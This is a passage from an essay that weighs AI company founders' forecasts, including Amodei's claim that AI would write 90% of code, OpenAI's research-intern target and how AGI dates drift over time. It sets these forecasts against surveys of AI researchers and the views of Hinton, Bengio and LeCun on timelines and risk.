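The founders' forecasts were more accurate about specific abilities than about the arrival of general superhuman intelligence. Several of the forecasts also say only that something "could" or "may" happen, so they count for less, whether they turned out right or wrong.

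### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei's forecast about code is the best documented of the misses. On 10 March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, without saying whose code. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all code. On that reading he was far off. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey in which programmers and their managers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted with 42% of their code in 2025. Even Google reached only 50% that autumn and 75% the following April.

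Redwood Research, an AI safety group, was more charitable and applied the forecast to Anthropic alone. Its *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written a little over seven months after the forecast, estimates that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared systems. The group guessed that reaching 90% would take nine to fifteen months in all. By May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, the figure was above 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. So the change took at least twice as long as Amodei expected.

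Still, that figure was in the low single digits in February 2025, the month before Amodei spoke, and a cautious extrapolation from there would have been much less accurate than his prediction. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that AI might well have been writing 90% of code on the anniversary of his prediction. The blogger had marked that date in his calendar because he hoped to laugh at the prediction.

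Amodei's response to the miss is more revealing than the miss itself. In the autumn of 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he narrowed the claim to "on many teams". A month or so earlier he had put the figure at "70, 80, 90%", a range that includes both a clear miss and a hit. Redwood Research was more troubled by his failure to admit the error than by the forecast, and noted that he had an incentive to make AI progress look fast.

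His answers to Benioff suggest he was sure he had been roughly right without having checked, as we would expect from motivated belief. A careful liar would have prepared a number, and someone who had simply followed the evidence would have said that it was taking longer than he had thought and explained why.

### OpenAI's research intern

Altman set his target in a livestream in October 2025. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes him as saying it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had met the first deadline. Constantin's *We now have an AI research intern* (2026) reports that Altman repeated the claim on stage at the company's developer conference later that month.

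OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a human in its research organisation worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to the agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The agents still needed supervision. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

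Altman deserves credit for a correct prediction, because he named a month and OpenAI had results to show by then. But OpenAI judged its own success, using an AI system to assess the agents, and "intern" can mean many things. Altman also had control over the outcome. OpenAI could move staff and computers towards the target, so its success is better evidence that he was trying to automate research than that he is good at forecasting. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist published a warning about the dangers of faster progress at the same time as the announcement, and hoped the industry would slow down, so the announcement wasn't simply an advertisement.

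### Does the date keep moving?

One miss doesn't show much about sincerity, since someone who gives an event even odds should expect to be wrong half the time. It is more useful to watch how a founder's date moves. If he expects AGI in 2028 and nothing changes his mind, he will say "four years" in 2024 and "two years" in 2026. A marketer who wants permanent excitement will say "two years" every time. We can measure the difference like this:

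**drift = months the forecast date has moved later ÷ months between the two forecasts**

A drift of 0 means the date hasn't moved, and a drift of 1 means it gets a year later with every year that passes.

| Founder | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Even odds of AGI by 2028 (June 2011) | About the same (2026) | About 0 |
| Altman | AI researcher by March 2028 (October 2025) | March 2028 (September 2026) | 0 |
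| Hassabis | AGI between 2030 and 2035 (April 2025) | Even odds by the end of 2030 (January 2026) | Below 0 |
| Amodei | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 (March 2025) | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 (June 2026) | About 0.8 |
| Musk | AI smarter than anyone by the end of 2025, or April 2026 (April 2024) | End of 2026, or end of 2027 (January 2026) | 0.6 to 0.95 |

The figure for Amodei is rough, because the first forecast comes from Anthropic's advice to the White House and the second from an essay in which he made the forecast conditional on the scaling laws holding. Even so, his predicted date and Musk's have each moved later by most of the time that passed between their forecasts.

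An honest forecaster's date for AGI should slip a little, because every month that passes without AGI rules out the earliest dates. It might even slip a lot. Suppose AGI depends on an insight that has a 30% chance of turning up in any given year. The chance that it turns up within two years is 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), and it will still be 51% next year if nobody has found it. A forecaster who thinks this way can honestly say "about two years" for a decade. But Amodei bases his forecasts on steady improvement as computing power grows, which implies that the wait should get shorter. If it doesn't, either progress was slower than he expected or the target was further off.

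Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026) accuses Amodei of making the same six-month forecast about programming in March 2025, October 2025 and January 2026. The accusation is unfair for January, when his forecast was broader. He said then that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's job from start to finish within six to twelve months, whereas in March he had said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. The January deadline hasn't passed yet.

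Musk has the weakest record. In 2022, before he founded xAI, he said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. Two years later, with a company to promote, he expected AI to outdo the smartest human by about the end of 2025. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in between, so he had a good reason to bring his date forward, but in 2020 he had already predicted superhuman AI by 2025. He also predicted in 2019 that more than a million self-driving Tesla taxis would be on the road the next year, and Tesla started a small service only in 2025. Musk has become richer throughout, so missed dates have done him very little harm. His forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of what he believes than Legg's are, although a chronic optimist would produce the same record without intending to mislead.

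Kokotajlo revised his forecast openly. He led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes off in 2027. Later in 2025 he moved his own estimate back by a few years, and his group published the reasoning behind its new forecasts. Amodei was just as open about why he changed his mind on slowing AI down, but he doesn't seem to have explained the changes to his dates. He will soon have another chance to do so. Redwood Research worried that if powerful AI didn't arrive by early 2027, he and Anthropic wouldn't admit they had been wrong to expect it, or would admit it late.

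### People with less to gain

The founders could still be right. A drug company's scientists badly want their new drug to work, and sometimes it does. But if we think the founders' interests have shaped their opinions, we should give those opinions less weight and look for people with different interests.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the smaller 2024 survey that Alexander cites, more than half gave it at least that chance.

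Researchers' forecasts are unreliable too. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date at which researchers saw even odds of it happening moved from 2047 to 2116, though the two questions are nearly the same. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date for every task at 2060, so that forecast moved 13 years closer just before Amodei and Musk began pushing theirs back. The founders have been too early by a year or two so far, and the researchers may turn out to have erred by much more in the other direction.

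Most of these researchers don't own shares in an AI company, but their grants and reputations grow when their field seems important. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer. But researchers can have a motive to see no danger. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and a pioneer of modern AI, wrote in 2023 that he had found it hard to accept that his life's work might be harmful. He has since started a nonprofit to build safer AI, so he now raises money partly by citing the danger.

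Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. In December 2024 he estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 30 years. He gains little from saying so and has said that part of him regrets his work. But he once taught Sutskever, and he and Bengio have worked in the same field for decades, so we shouldn't treat their warnings as independent.

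Sceptics have interests as well. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that award, dismissed talk of an existential threat as "complete B.S." in 2024, while he was working for Meta. He has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, though they have improved a great deal in that time. In late 2025 he left to start a company based on a different approach, so his scepticism is now part of his pitch to investors. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have less at stake, though they have written a sceptical book about AI. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organisations change slowly. They could be right about that even if AI research speeds up as sharply as the founders predict.

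The founders' estimates of the danger are close to those of people who don't profit from AI. Amodei's 10 to 25% and Musk's 10 to 20% overlap with Hinton's figure, and about half of the surveyed researchers gave at least 10%. A founder needs no special motive to hold a view that is common among his peers. But in 2023 the founders expected human-level AI some 20 years sooner than the typical researcher did. Self-interest and selection could explain part of that gap, but so could what the founders had seen in their own laboratories, and AI has since improved faster than most outsiders expected.
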